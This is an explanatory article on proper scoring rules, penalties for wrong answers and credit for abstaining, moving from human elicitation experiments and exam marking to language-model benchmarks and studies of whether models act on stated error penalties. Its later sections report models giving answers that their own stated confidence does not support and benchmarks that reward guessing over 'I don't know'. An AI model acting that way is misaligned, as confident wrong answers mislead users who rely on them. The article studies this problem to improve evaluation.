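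### Every proper score is a mixture of bets

The random-threshold bet produces a Brier penalty because it weights all thresholds equally. Weighting some thresholds more than others produces other proper scores.

In the simplest case, there is a single threshold t. A ticket costs t and pays 1 if the answer is right, and the grader buys it for the reporter whenever the reported probability q is above t. Compared with someone who knows the outcome in advance, the reporter loses t if the grader buys the ticket and the answer is wrong, and 1 − t if the grader doesn't buy it and the answer is right. If the reporter's actual probability is p, the expected loss is t(1 − p) for buying and p(1 − t) for not buying, so buying is better exactly when p is above t. An honest report therefore always leads to the better choice. But the rule is not strictly proper, since with t at 90%, reports of 20% and 85%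 lead to the same choice.

A scoring rule can add up many such bets at different thresholds, each with its own weight. The honest report p is best for each bet separately, so it is best for the total. If every interval of thresholds carries some weight, the total is strictly proper, because a false report q takes the wrong side of every bet with a threshold between p and q.

The reverse also holds, which is more surprising. Apart from minor technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of threshold bets. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989), and prove similar results for forecasts of averages and quantiles.

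For smooth scores, the proof starts from the two formulas that turn a convex curve G into a score, G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) for a right answer and G(q) − qG′(q) for a wrong one. Differentiating them shows that when the reporter raises its report slightly, from t to t + dt, the score for a right answer rises by (1 − t)G″(t)dt and the score for a wrong answer falls by tG″(t)dt. The reporter would gain or lose the same amounts by buying G″(t)dt tickets at price t. Reporting q is therefore the same as buying a few tickets at every price from 0 up to q. The number bought at each price is G″, which measures how sharply the curve bends and is never negative because G is convex.

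The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], and the spherical score has a weight of 1/(t² + (1 − t)²)^(3/2).

| Rule | Weight at t = 50% | t = 70% | t = 90% | t = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 4 | 4.8 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Spherical | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 99%, the bettor risks 99 points to win one. The logarithmic score gives such bets about 50 times as much weight as the Brier score does, which is why it penalises false certainty so heavily. Its weights also explain why it penalises saying 90% when you believe 70% more than saying 70% when you believe 90%. The worst bets you accept by overstating have thresholds near 90%, where the weight is high, while the best bets you miss by understating have thresholds near 70%, where the weight is lower.

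### Which bets should count

The weights give a practical way to choose a scoring rule, because each threshold corresponds to a decision someone might base on the report. A programmer who merges an AI-written change only if it is at least 90% likely to work has a threshold of 90%, and cares little whether a report of 40% should have been 55%. The Brier score suits a group of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

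The choice can change which model looks better. The next table uses the same ten hypothetical answers, six of them right, and adds a fourth style of reporting, "overstated", which reports 99% where the graded style reports 80% and otherwise matches it. The threshold columns show the average loss on a single bet at that price, compared with knowing the outcome. Lower is better in every column except the last.

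| Reports | t = 30% | t = 50% | t = 70% | t = 90% | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded (80% or 40%) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.59 |
| Overstated (99% or 40%) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.80 |
| Constant (60%) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| Inflated (95% or 85%) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.31 | −0.92 |

The overstated reports get a better Brier score than the constant ones but a worse logarithmic score. Both scores are proper, so neither ranking is wrong. The overstated reports lead to better decisions at 50% and 70% and worse ones at 90%, and the two scores give these gains and losses different weights.

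Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. The graded reports are at least as good as the other three at every threshold, including those the table leaves out, so no proper score can rank them lower. Ehm and colleagues recommend a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecaster's average loss against the threshold. If one line is never above the other, the choice of proper score can't reverse the ranking. If the lines cross, the diagram shows which forecaster is better for users at each threshold. A developer comparing two models would learn more from this diagram than from a single Brier score.

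A scoring rule can also put all its weight on one threshold, as in a test with a fixed, announced penalty for wrong answers. Such a rule reveals less about the forecaster's probability but concentrates the incentive at that threshold. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) studies how to reward a forecaster for gathering information and finds that the best rule for a single quantity is a simple two-way bet.

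### What people do when their reports are paid

Economists have tested these designs on people, usually with events whose probability the participants already know. The economists can then easily recognise an honest report, because it matches that probability.

The rule they now use most converts the Brier score into a chance of winning a prize. A participant who reports q wins with probability 1 − (q − y)², where y is now 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Like the random-threshold bet, this should make risk attitude irrelevant. Hossain and Okui tried it on 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan, who saw how many of an urn's 100 balls were of each colour and then reported the chance of drawing a particular colour. After ten practice rounds, each student played one round for a prize under this rule and one in which the Brier score determined a sum of money.

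Reports were closer to the truth under the lottery rule, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 10.3 percentage points, against 13.0 when the students earned money directly. The paper describes the lottery reports as 8 points closer, but that figure is the square root of the difference between the two average squared errors, and it exaggerates the gain. The pattern of errors supports the theory better than their size does. More risk-averse students gave reports closer to 50% under the money rule, but the study found no such link under the lottery rule. In a second experiment, 62 students estimated a company's earnings, a task in which risk aversion shouldn't distort the best report, and the two rules performed about equally well.

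Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same result for probabilities when each participant faced only one of the rules. The evidence on lottery payments in general is more mixed. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink reported in 1999 that paying people in lottery tickets made their choices less consistent with risk neutrality than paying them in money did.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether participants report more honestly when they know the payment rule. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, such as eight in ten, and asked them to report that probability. Under the lottery rule, the report affected the student's chance of winning $8. Every student read that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning,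 but only one group also saw the exact chances for each possible report.

The students who saw the numbers gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Most of the additional false reports fell between the true probability and 50%.

If the true probability that the urn is red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it can look like a good trade because it gives up 5 points to gain 15. A report of 50% wins 75% of the time whatever the colour, and one participant said they mostly reported 50% for that reason.

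Attitudes to risk did not predict who would do this, so the lottery rule may have removed one cause of distortion and left another. Part of the problem was arithmetic. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator that combined the two chances into one, false reports fell to 32.5% and no longer leaned towards 50%, but they were still more common than in the group without numbers. In another version, students saw no payoffs in advance and learned after each round what chance their report had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

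Danz and colleagues also removed the question about beliefs. They showed 162 people the pairs of winning chances and told them how likely each half of the pair was to count. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. This is strong evidence that the payoffs themselves lead people to choose the middle, because these participants had no belief to report and so could not have misunderstood how to report it.

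This kind of distortion can change a study's conclusion. In a repeat of a well-known experiment on competition, men rated their chance of coming first in a group of four higher than equally capable women did. The gap was about 15 percentage points when participants did not see the payoff numbers. When they did, it was 4 points and not statistically significant, mainly because the men's reports moved towards the middle.

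Showing people how little a lie would reduce their chance of winning made their reports worse. Both groups could win $8 and knew that accuracy gave them the best chance, so the result doesn't show that people are more honest when nothing is at stake. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid reports were more accurate than unpaid ones. But in an online experiment, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complex payment rules with plain, unpaid questions. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that the rules' theoretical benefits did not always produce better data.

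A short description of the rule did little harm. Danz and colleagues told another group how two random draws would decide whether they won, but gave no table of chances, and 24.5% of that group's reports were false. This is convenient for experimenters but somewhat unsatisfying, because the payoffs are supposed to make people honest, yet the method works best when people don't examine them.

Because small lies are penalized so little, Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. If a researcher needs to know only whether a belief is above 30%, one question about that cut-off can carry a larger penalty for a wrong choice. A cautious person also can't choose a report in between. For a language model, the corresponding choice is whether to answer or to say "I don't know".

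## Credit for abstaining and penalties for errors

A test can turn this choice into a bet by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

p − L(1 − p)

points. This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so answering pays only when

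p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. An examiner who wants a particular threshold can rearrange the formula and set L = t/(1 − t). The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
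| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues, who suggest these thresholds in a 2025 preprint, mistakenly list a penalty of 2 for t = 75%. Their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

This is the single-threshold ticket bet with both payoffs divided by 1 − t, so the gain changes from 1 − t to 1 and the loss from t to t/(1 − t).

A test can also give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t, then answering earns p on average, so it is again the better choice only when p is above t. The two schemes are equivalent. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t), which is −L, for a wrong answer. Shifting and rescaling every score this way changes neither the best choice on a question nor the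 ranking of the models.

Kalai and colleagues prefer abstention credit because it is easier to explain. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point, a test-taker should guess when more than 75% sure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) gives the threshold for any set of scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, as long as a right answer earns more than an abstention and a wrong answer earns no more than an abstention. The threshold is the difference between the scores for abstaining and being wrong, divided by the difference between the scores for being right and being wrong. A test-taker who wants the highest expected score needs only this threshold to decide how sure to be before answering.

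### An example with 100 questions

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Model B answers 60 questions, gets 50 right and abstains on the other 40.

| Penalty L | Model A (60 right, 40 wrong) | Model B (50 right, 10 wrong) | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | −60 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | −300 | −40 | 0 |

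Model A has ten more right answers than model B and 30 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a third of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%. A therefore scores higher on accuracy, which has a threshold of zero, but B scores higher under all three penalties.

With a penalty of 9, both models score lower than one that never answers. A model scores higher than that only if the share of its answers that are right is above t, and that share is 60% for A and 83% for B. Some of B's 60 answers may still have had a 99% chance of being right, and B could have scored well by giving only those.

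### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is high enough. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it, and showed that the best rule is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold set by the costs of errors and rejections. Ravikumar's general formula is Chow's rule applied to benchmarks.

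A higher threshold prevents errors but leaves more questions unanswered. A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, a researcher ranks the answers by confidence and adds them from most to least confident, tracking the risk as coverage grows.

Six of the ten hypothetical answers from earlier are right. The graded reports give 80% to five answers, one of which is wrong, so the risk is 20% at 50% coverage. At full coverage it is 40%. The constant reports give 60% to every answer, so they provide no basis for choosing which to keep, and a random half has an expected risk of 40% too. The inflated reports (95% and 85%) rank the answers in the same order as the graded ones, so they produce the same curve. Like AUROC, the curve measures discrimination but not calibration.

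A fixed penalty tests both. Suppose the penalty L is 3 and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above 75%. With the graded reports, it answers five questions and scores 4 − 3 = 1. With the constant reports, it abstains on every question and scores 0. With the inflated reports, it answers all ten and scores 6 − 12 = −6, even though it knows as much as it does with the graded reports.

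A single answer or abstention, though, shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. Asking the same question at other thresholds narrows the range. For example, a model that answers at 50% and 75% but abstains at 90% has a confidence between 75% and 90%. This assumes that the model acts on the threshold, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Negative marking in exams

Many exams for people have used this kind of scoring. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. These exams announce the marking scheme in advance, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

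Exam penalties are usually much milder than those in the tables above. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That sets the threshold at 20%, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gained nothing on average, but guessing after eliminating an option did. NEET, the exam for Indian medical schools, gives four marks for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. The threshold is again 20%, but the questions have four options, so even a blind guess gains a quarter of a mark on average. The AMC 10 and 12 contests give credit for blanks instead of penalizing errors. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, which makes the threshold 25%.

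In certainty-based marking, which Tony Gardner-Medwin developed at University College London, students answer every question and choose one of three levels of certainty. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks depending on the level, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Moving from the lowest level to the middle one gains one mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, so it raises the expected mark when the student's confidence is above 67%. Moving from the middle level to the highest gains one mark or loses four, so it raises the expected mark when confidence is above 80%. The scheme is a proper scoring rule made of two threshold bets, and a student's choice shows which of three ranges their confidence falls in.

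### Stating the penalty in the question

Benchmarks for language models rarely score answers the way these exams do. The ten that Kalai and colleagues surveyed came from four leaderboards that developers watch closely: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Only one of the ten, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know". It uses a language model to rate replies to real user requests out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

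Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't discourage wrong answers, because a wrong answer given with 0% confidence adds nothing to the calibration error. A user who ignores the stated confidence still receives false statements.

If a test doesn't state its error penalty L, the model has no way to set the right confidence threshold for abstaining. A model that abstains below 50% confidence will answer too often on a test with L = 9 and too rarely on one with L = 0. No fixed threshold is best for every hidden penalty, unless the model is always right.

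Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which are test questions that include the scoring rules for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the question could explain that a right answer receives 1 and a wrong one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. If there is no penalty, the instruction would be to make a best guess. Whatever the penalty, the model's optimal policy is to answer when its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A researcher can check it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

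They also want developers of existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because a specialised hallucination test has little influence while the prominent leaderboards reward guessing. This argument is plausible, but the paper's experiment tests only whether changing the scoring would favour a particular technique, not whether developers would then adopt that technique.

### The SimpleQA experiment

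Kalai and colleagues compared ordinary answering with their two-sample check, which makes a model abstain when its two answers conflict. They tested both methods on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without stating the scoring rule. The table gives the average score per question.

| Model and method | L = 0, unstated | L = 1, unstated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
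| Gemini 3 Pro, two samples | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, two samples | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4, two samples | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two samples | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check improves every score when the rule is stated, but lowers the models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points when it isn't. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt the check.

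However, the penalty contributes more to this result than stating the rule does. With L = 1, the check already has an advantage when the rule is unstated, and for three of the four models that advantage is larger than when the rule is stated. The researchers also changed the method in the open test with L = 0, where the model picks the better of its two answers because abstaining makes no sense. The small gains in that column show that a second attempt helps a model guess, and they are not evidence that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

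A stronger argument for open rubrics is that they make accuracy a fairer measure. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 when it wasn't told how the test worked to 0.46 when it was instructed to guess. Its gap behind GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4, so a large part of the original gap reflected a greater willingness to abstain rather than less knowledge. The effect is clearer in the full results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

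| Model | Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | L = 0, stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | L = 0, stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models are instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini. Without that instruction, a one-point penalty for each error gives GPT-5-mini −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, does much better by this measure, but a model that abstained on every question would have outscored both.

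Without the two-sample check, all four leading models also scored below zero at the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, even though the question stated the rule. The threshold at L = 3 is 75%, so fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give at that penalty were right. SimpleQA consists of questions that models tended to get wrong, so these results probably overstate how badly the models would do on everyday questions.

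### Benchmarks that penalise errors

The most prominent public test with an error penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L is 1 and the scale runs from −100 to 100.

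The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, published around the benchmark's launch in November 2025, reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 4.8. The best scores were far higher by the start of November 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

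The leading models reach similar scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it gets 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and only 4.6% wrong. The table shows how the same answers score under other penalties.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
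| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Someone who can easily check each answer might prefer Claude, while someone who will act on the answers without checking them should prefer Gemini. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, which might have abstained more often if its prompt had included the penalty of 3 or 9 points per error.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which measures wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. The rate is a poor guide by itself, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. Argon's net score was outside the top three, which means it was right on fewer than half the questions.

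The hallucination rate also enters the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. If the index simply adds the two parts, an additional correct answer can lower a model's total. Out of 100 questions, a model with 68 right, 22 wrong and 10 unanswered gets 6.80 index points for accuracy and 1.56 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.36 in total. If it instead answers one of those ten correctly, the accuracy part rises to 6.90. But the 22 wrong answers are now divided by 31 wrong or unanswered questions instead of 32, so the non-hallucination part falls to 1.45 and the total to 8.35. With a net score, a new right answer always raises the total.

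Some developers now report net scores themselves. In a September 2026 system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic noted that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. The newer model would look better on accuracy alone because it gives more right answers, but it also gives more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Penalties are also useful for testing finished products. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. It set L at 4, a threshold of 80%, without telling the systems. Gemini's system had the highest accuracy, 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's had the higher penalised score, 0.862 against 0.793. The difference in penalised scores was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

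The systems differed most clearly on 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents. Gemini's system answered them in 98% of trials, OpenAI's in 22% and CustomGPT.ai's in 17%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product came last on the penalised score. They counted every answer to these questions as an error, even a true one, because the system must have drawn it from the model's memory. That rule suits a company that wants answers only from its own files, but not a user who would accept a true answer from any source.

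### No single penalty fits every use

The harm an error does depends on how someone uses the answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented weight limit for a lift. For the lift, a limit that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, but a single L penalizes all errors equally.

The choice of penalty can decide which model ranks first. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models. With L = 1, OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first. With L = 2, it fell to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, although Sonnet answered only a quarter of the questions and got 5.7% of the full set right. Every model scored below zero under both penalties, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have ranked first in both cases with a score of zero.

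Such a result is correct for a user who faces those penalties, but it doesn't show which model knows more. Ravikumar proposes publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that readers can find the one that matches their own use. He would also publish each model's abstention rate and a proper score for its stated confidence in the answers it gives. This seems clearly better than picking one penalty, and it takes little extra work, because anyone can calculate the scores for different penalties from the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. However, these scores describe only how a model behaves by default. Finding out how it would behave under each penalty requires a new run with the rule stated.

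High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. A model that answered every question correctly but was marked wrong on that share of them would score 0.87 per question with L = 1, but only 0.35 with L = 9. Above a threshold of about 93.5%, it would score higher by leaving the whole test blank. A benchmark with severe penalties therefore needs an answer key with far fewer errors than one that measures only accuracy.

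Open rubrics remove the need to choose one penalty for everyone, but Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model that follows stated penalties perfectly would still have to judge from context how much an error matters, and a test with stated penalties doesn't measure that skill. Some replies also don't fit the categories of right, wrong and abstaining. "Probably 1912, but check" gives the user an answer and a warning. A model writing a biography with thirty possible claims can leave out the four it doubts. If one of the remaining 26 is false, a rule that scores the whole reply as right or wrong gives the model no credit for the rest.

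## Whether models respond to stakes stated in the prompt

An open rubric gives a model the threshold t, but the model may not act on it. Suppose a question states a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, and the model answers wrongly. The model may have been more than 90% confident, in which case it followed the rule and was unlucky or overconfident. Or it may have treated "I don't know" as an unacceptable reply, had no useful estimate of its chance of being right, or had a useful estimate but ignored the penalty. It loses 9 points in every case, so the score doesn't show which of these happened.

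### What following a stake requires

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists three requirements for a model to follow a stated threshold t. Abstaining must be among the replies the model will give, its estimate of p must tend to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, and it must compare that estimate with t. An experimenter can test each requirement separately by changing one part of the prompt at a time.

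An experimenter can test whether the model treats abstaining as an option by keeping t fixed and adding a line to the prompt that states which reply counts as abstaining. If the model then abstains much more often, the original wording was discouraging abstention, and the earlier low rate is weak evidence of the model's confidence.

To test whether the model compares anything with the threshold t, the experimenter asks the same questions at several values of t. Changing t doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right, so a model that follows the rule never answers at 90% a question it declined at 50%, and the share of questions it answers can't rise with t. Passing this test proves little, because a model that declines every question also passes. In a more direct test, the prompt states the probability that the answer is right, so the model only has to compare that number with t.

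To test the estimate itself, the experimenter looks at which questions the model answers. If it answers 60 out of 100, the experimenter compares its accuracy on those 60 with the accuracy it would have had on the 60 that another measure of confidence ranks highest. The two sets must be the same size, because answering fewer questions usually raises accuracy by itself.

The main studies also share a scale for scores. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right. Its average penalised score per question is its coverage times a − L(1 − a), and dividing by 1 + L turns this into

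coverage × (a − t).

A model that never answers scores 0, while one that answers half the questions at t = 90% and gets 80% of those answers right scores 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.05.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost L points and "ABSTAIN" earned nothing, and they raised L as high as 100, where the confidence threshold for answering is 99%. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer.

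On Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered almost every question at every penalty, although a model that followed the rule would have left most questions blank at the higher penalties. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either. Wang and colleagues list this as a failing in their abstract, but correctly call it desirable in an appendix. The penalty should affect only whether a model answers, not the confidence it honestly reports, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is correct.

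The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the optimal rule themselves, counting an answer only if the stated confidence q was at least t. The table shows results for three of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, where t is at least 91%.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score with own decisions | Score with the rule |
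|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The rule also raised the scores of the other seven models, by between 0.31 and 0.68. This is good evidence that the models answered questions they should have skipped, given their own stated confidence, but weaker evidence that the stated confidence was informative. All the scores in the last column are still below zero, so each model would have done better by leaving every question blank. GPT-5-nano gained the most because it seldom claimed to be 91% sure, so the rule made it abstain on nearly everything.

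The rule also raised all ten scores on GPQA Diamond, and nine of them ended above zero. But each score is an average that includes low penalties, at which answering is usually the better choice.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which tested 11 models with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The prompts asked for the answer that "maximizes the expected reward". On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, the prompts listed "I don't know" as option E. No model chose it at any penalty in about 70,000 replies, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a 100-point penalty, even a model that gets only 6% wrong loses an average of about 5 points per question by answering everything.

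So telling a model how to abstain isn't always enough to make it do so. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none, but their results on the harder GPQA questions don't fit so strong a claim. Adding a penalty of 100 raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 4.9% to 20.8% and that of DeepSeek's chat model from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models responded to the penalty, though much less than a 99% confidence threshold would require.

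One of their transcripts shows how hard it can be to judge a single decision. DeepSeek-V3, facing a penalty of 5 points, had to calculate the combined salary of two people four years after a known date. It noted that the problem was ambiguous, wrote "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then answered 99,076.92. The researchers count this as a wrong answer that the model should have withheld. But one salary was $40,000, which was 30% higher than the other, so the other was $30,769. If both rose by 40%, a natural reading of the problem, the total is $99,076.92. The answer key seems to be wrong, and answering may have been the better decision.

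### Naming the reply matters more than the threshold

Moon's experiments separate the effect of offering the option to abstain from the effect of the threshold. The main group consists of 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 at three stages of training each. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The questions were short factual ones from the public datasets TriviaQA and PopQA.

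The prompt used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, in which an abstention earns t. Half the runs added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 questions.

| Models | Rule only: t = 50% | 75% | 90% | Rule and "I abstain" line: t = 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
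| OLMo 3 7B, as released | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 36% | 37% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At t = 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

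The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt had no scoring rule, and so no stake. A plain request to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention. Rewording the 75% rule without adding the line produced between 10% and 35%. An experimenter who compared an ordinary prompt with one that included both the rule and the line would see abstention rise sharply, and could easily attribute the increase to the stake.

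Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it also didn't rise without the line, when there was plenty of room. Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and two other models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, and a higher threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

Flat abstention could also be correct, since a model that thought nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right should decline them at every threshold. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions and got only 32% of those right when Moon made it guess, so declining them as a group looks reasonable. But a model that could pick out its more reliable answers would have given some of them at t = 50%, and the results with an external threshold show that these models have a signal that can identify such answers.

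The decisions made without the extra line are harder to defend. Moon asked each question at five thresholds between 50% and 99%. On 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% in the worst case, a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one. No fixed level of confidence in the answer can justify that. Moon points out that seeing a high threshold might change a model's confidence, and noise could cause some of the reversals.

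A good score at one threshold doesn't prove that a model follows the rule either. At t = 75%, without the extra line, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.08 above a model that never answers. The table shows that it declined about as many questions at 50% as at 90%, so its usual level of caution happened to suit that threshold.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be right. To rule this out, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer to each of 50 questions, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining.

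If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule answers at t = 50% and abstains at t = 90%. If the stated probability is 95%, it answers at both values of t. Moon's measure is the drop in the tendency to answer as t rises in cases where the rule calls for a switch, minus the drop in cases where it doesn't. It equals 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores t. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

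Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) for the answer roughly as much weight as the probability supplied in the prompt, so they may have been comparing t with a different probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability, but its released version still reached only 0.09.

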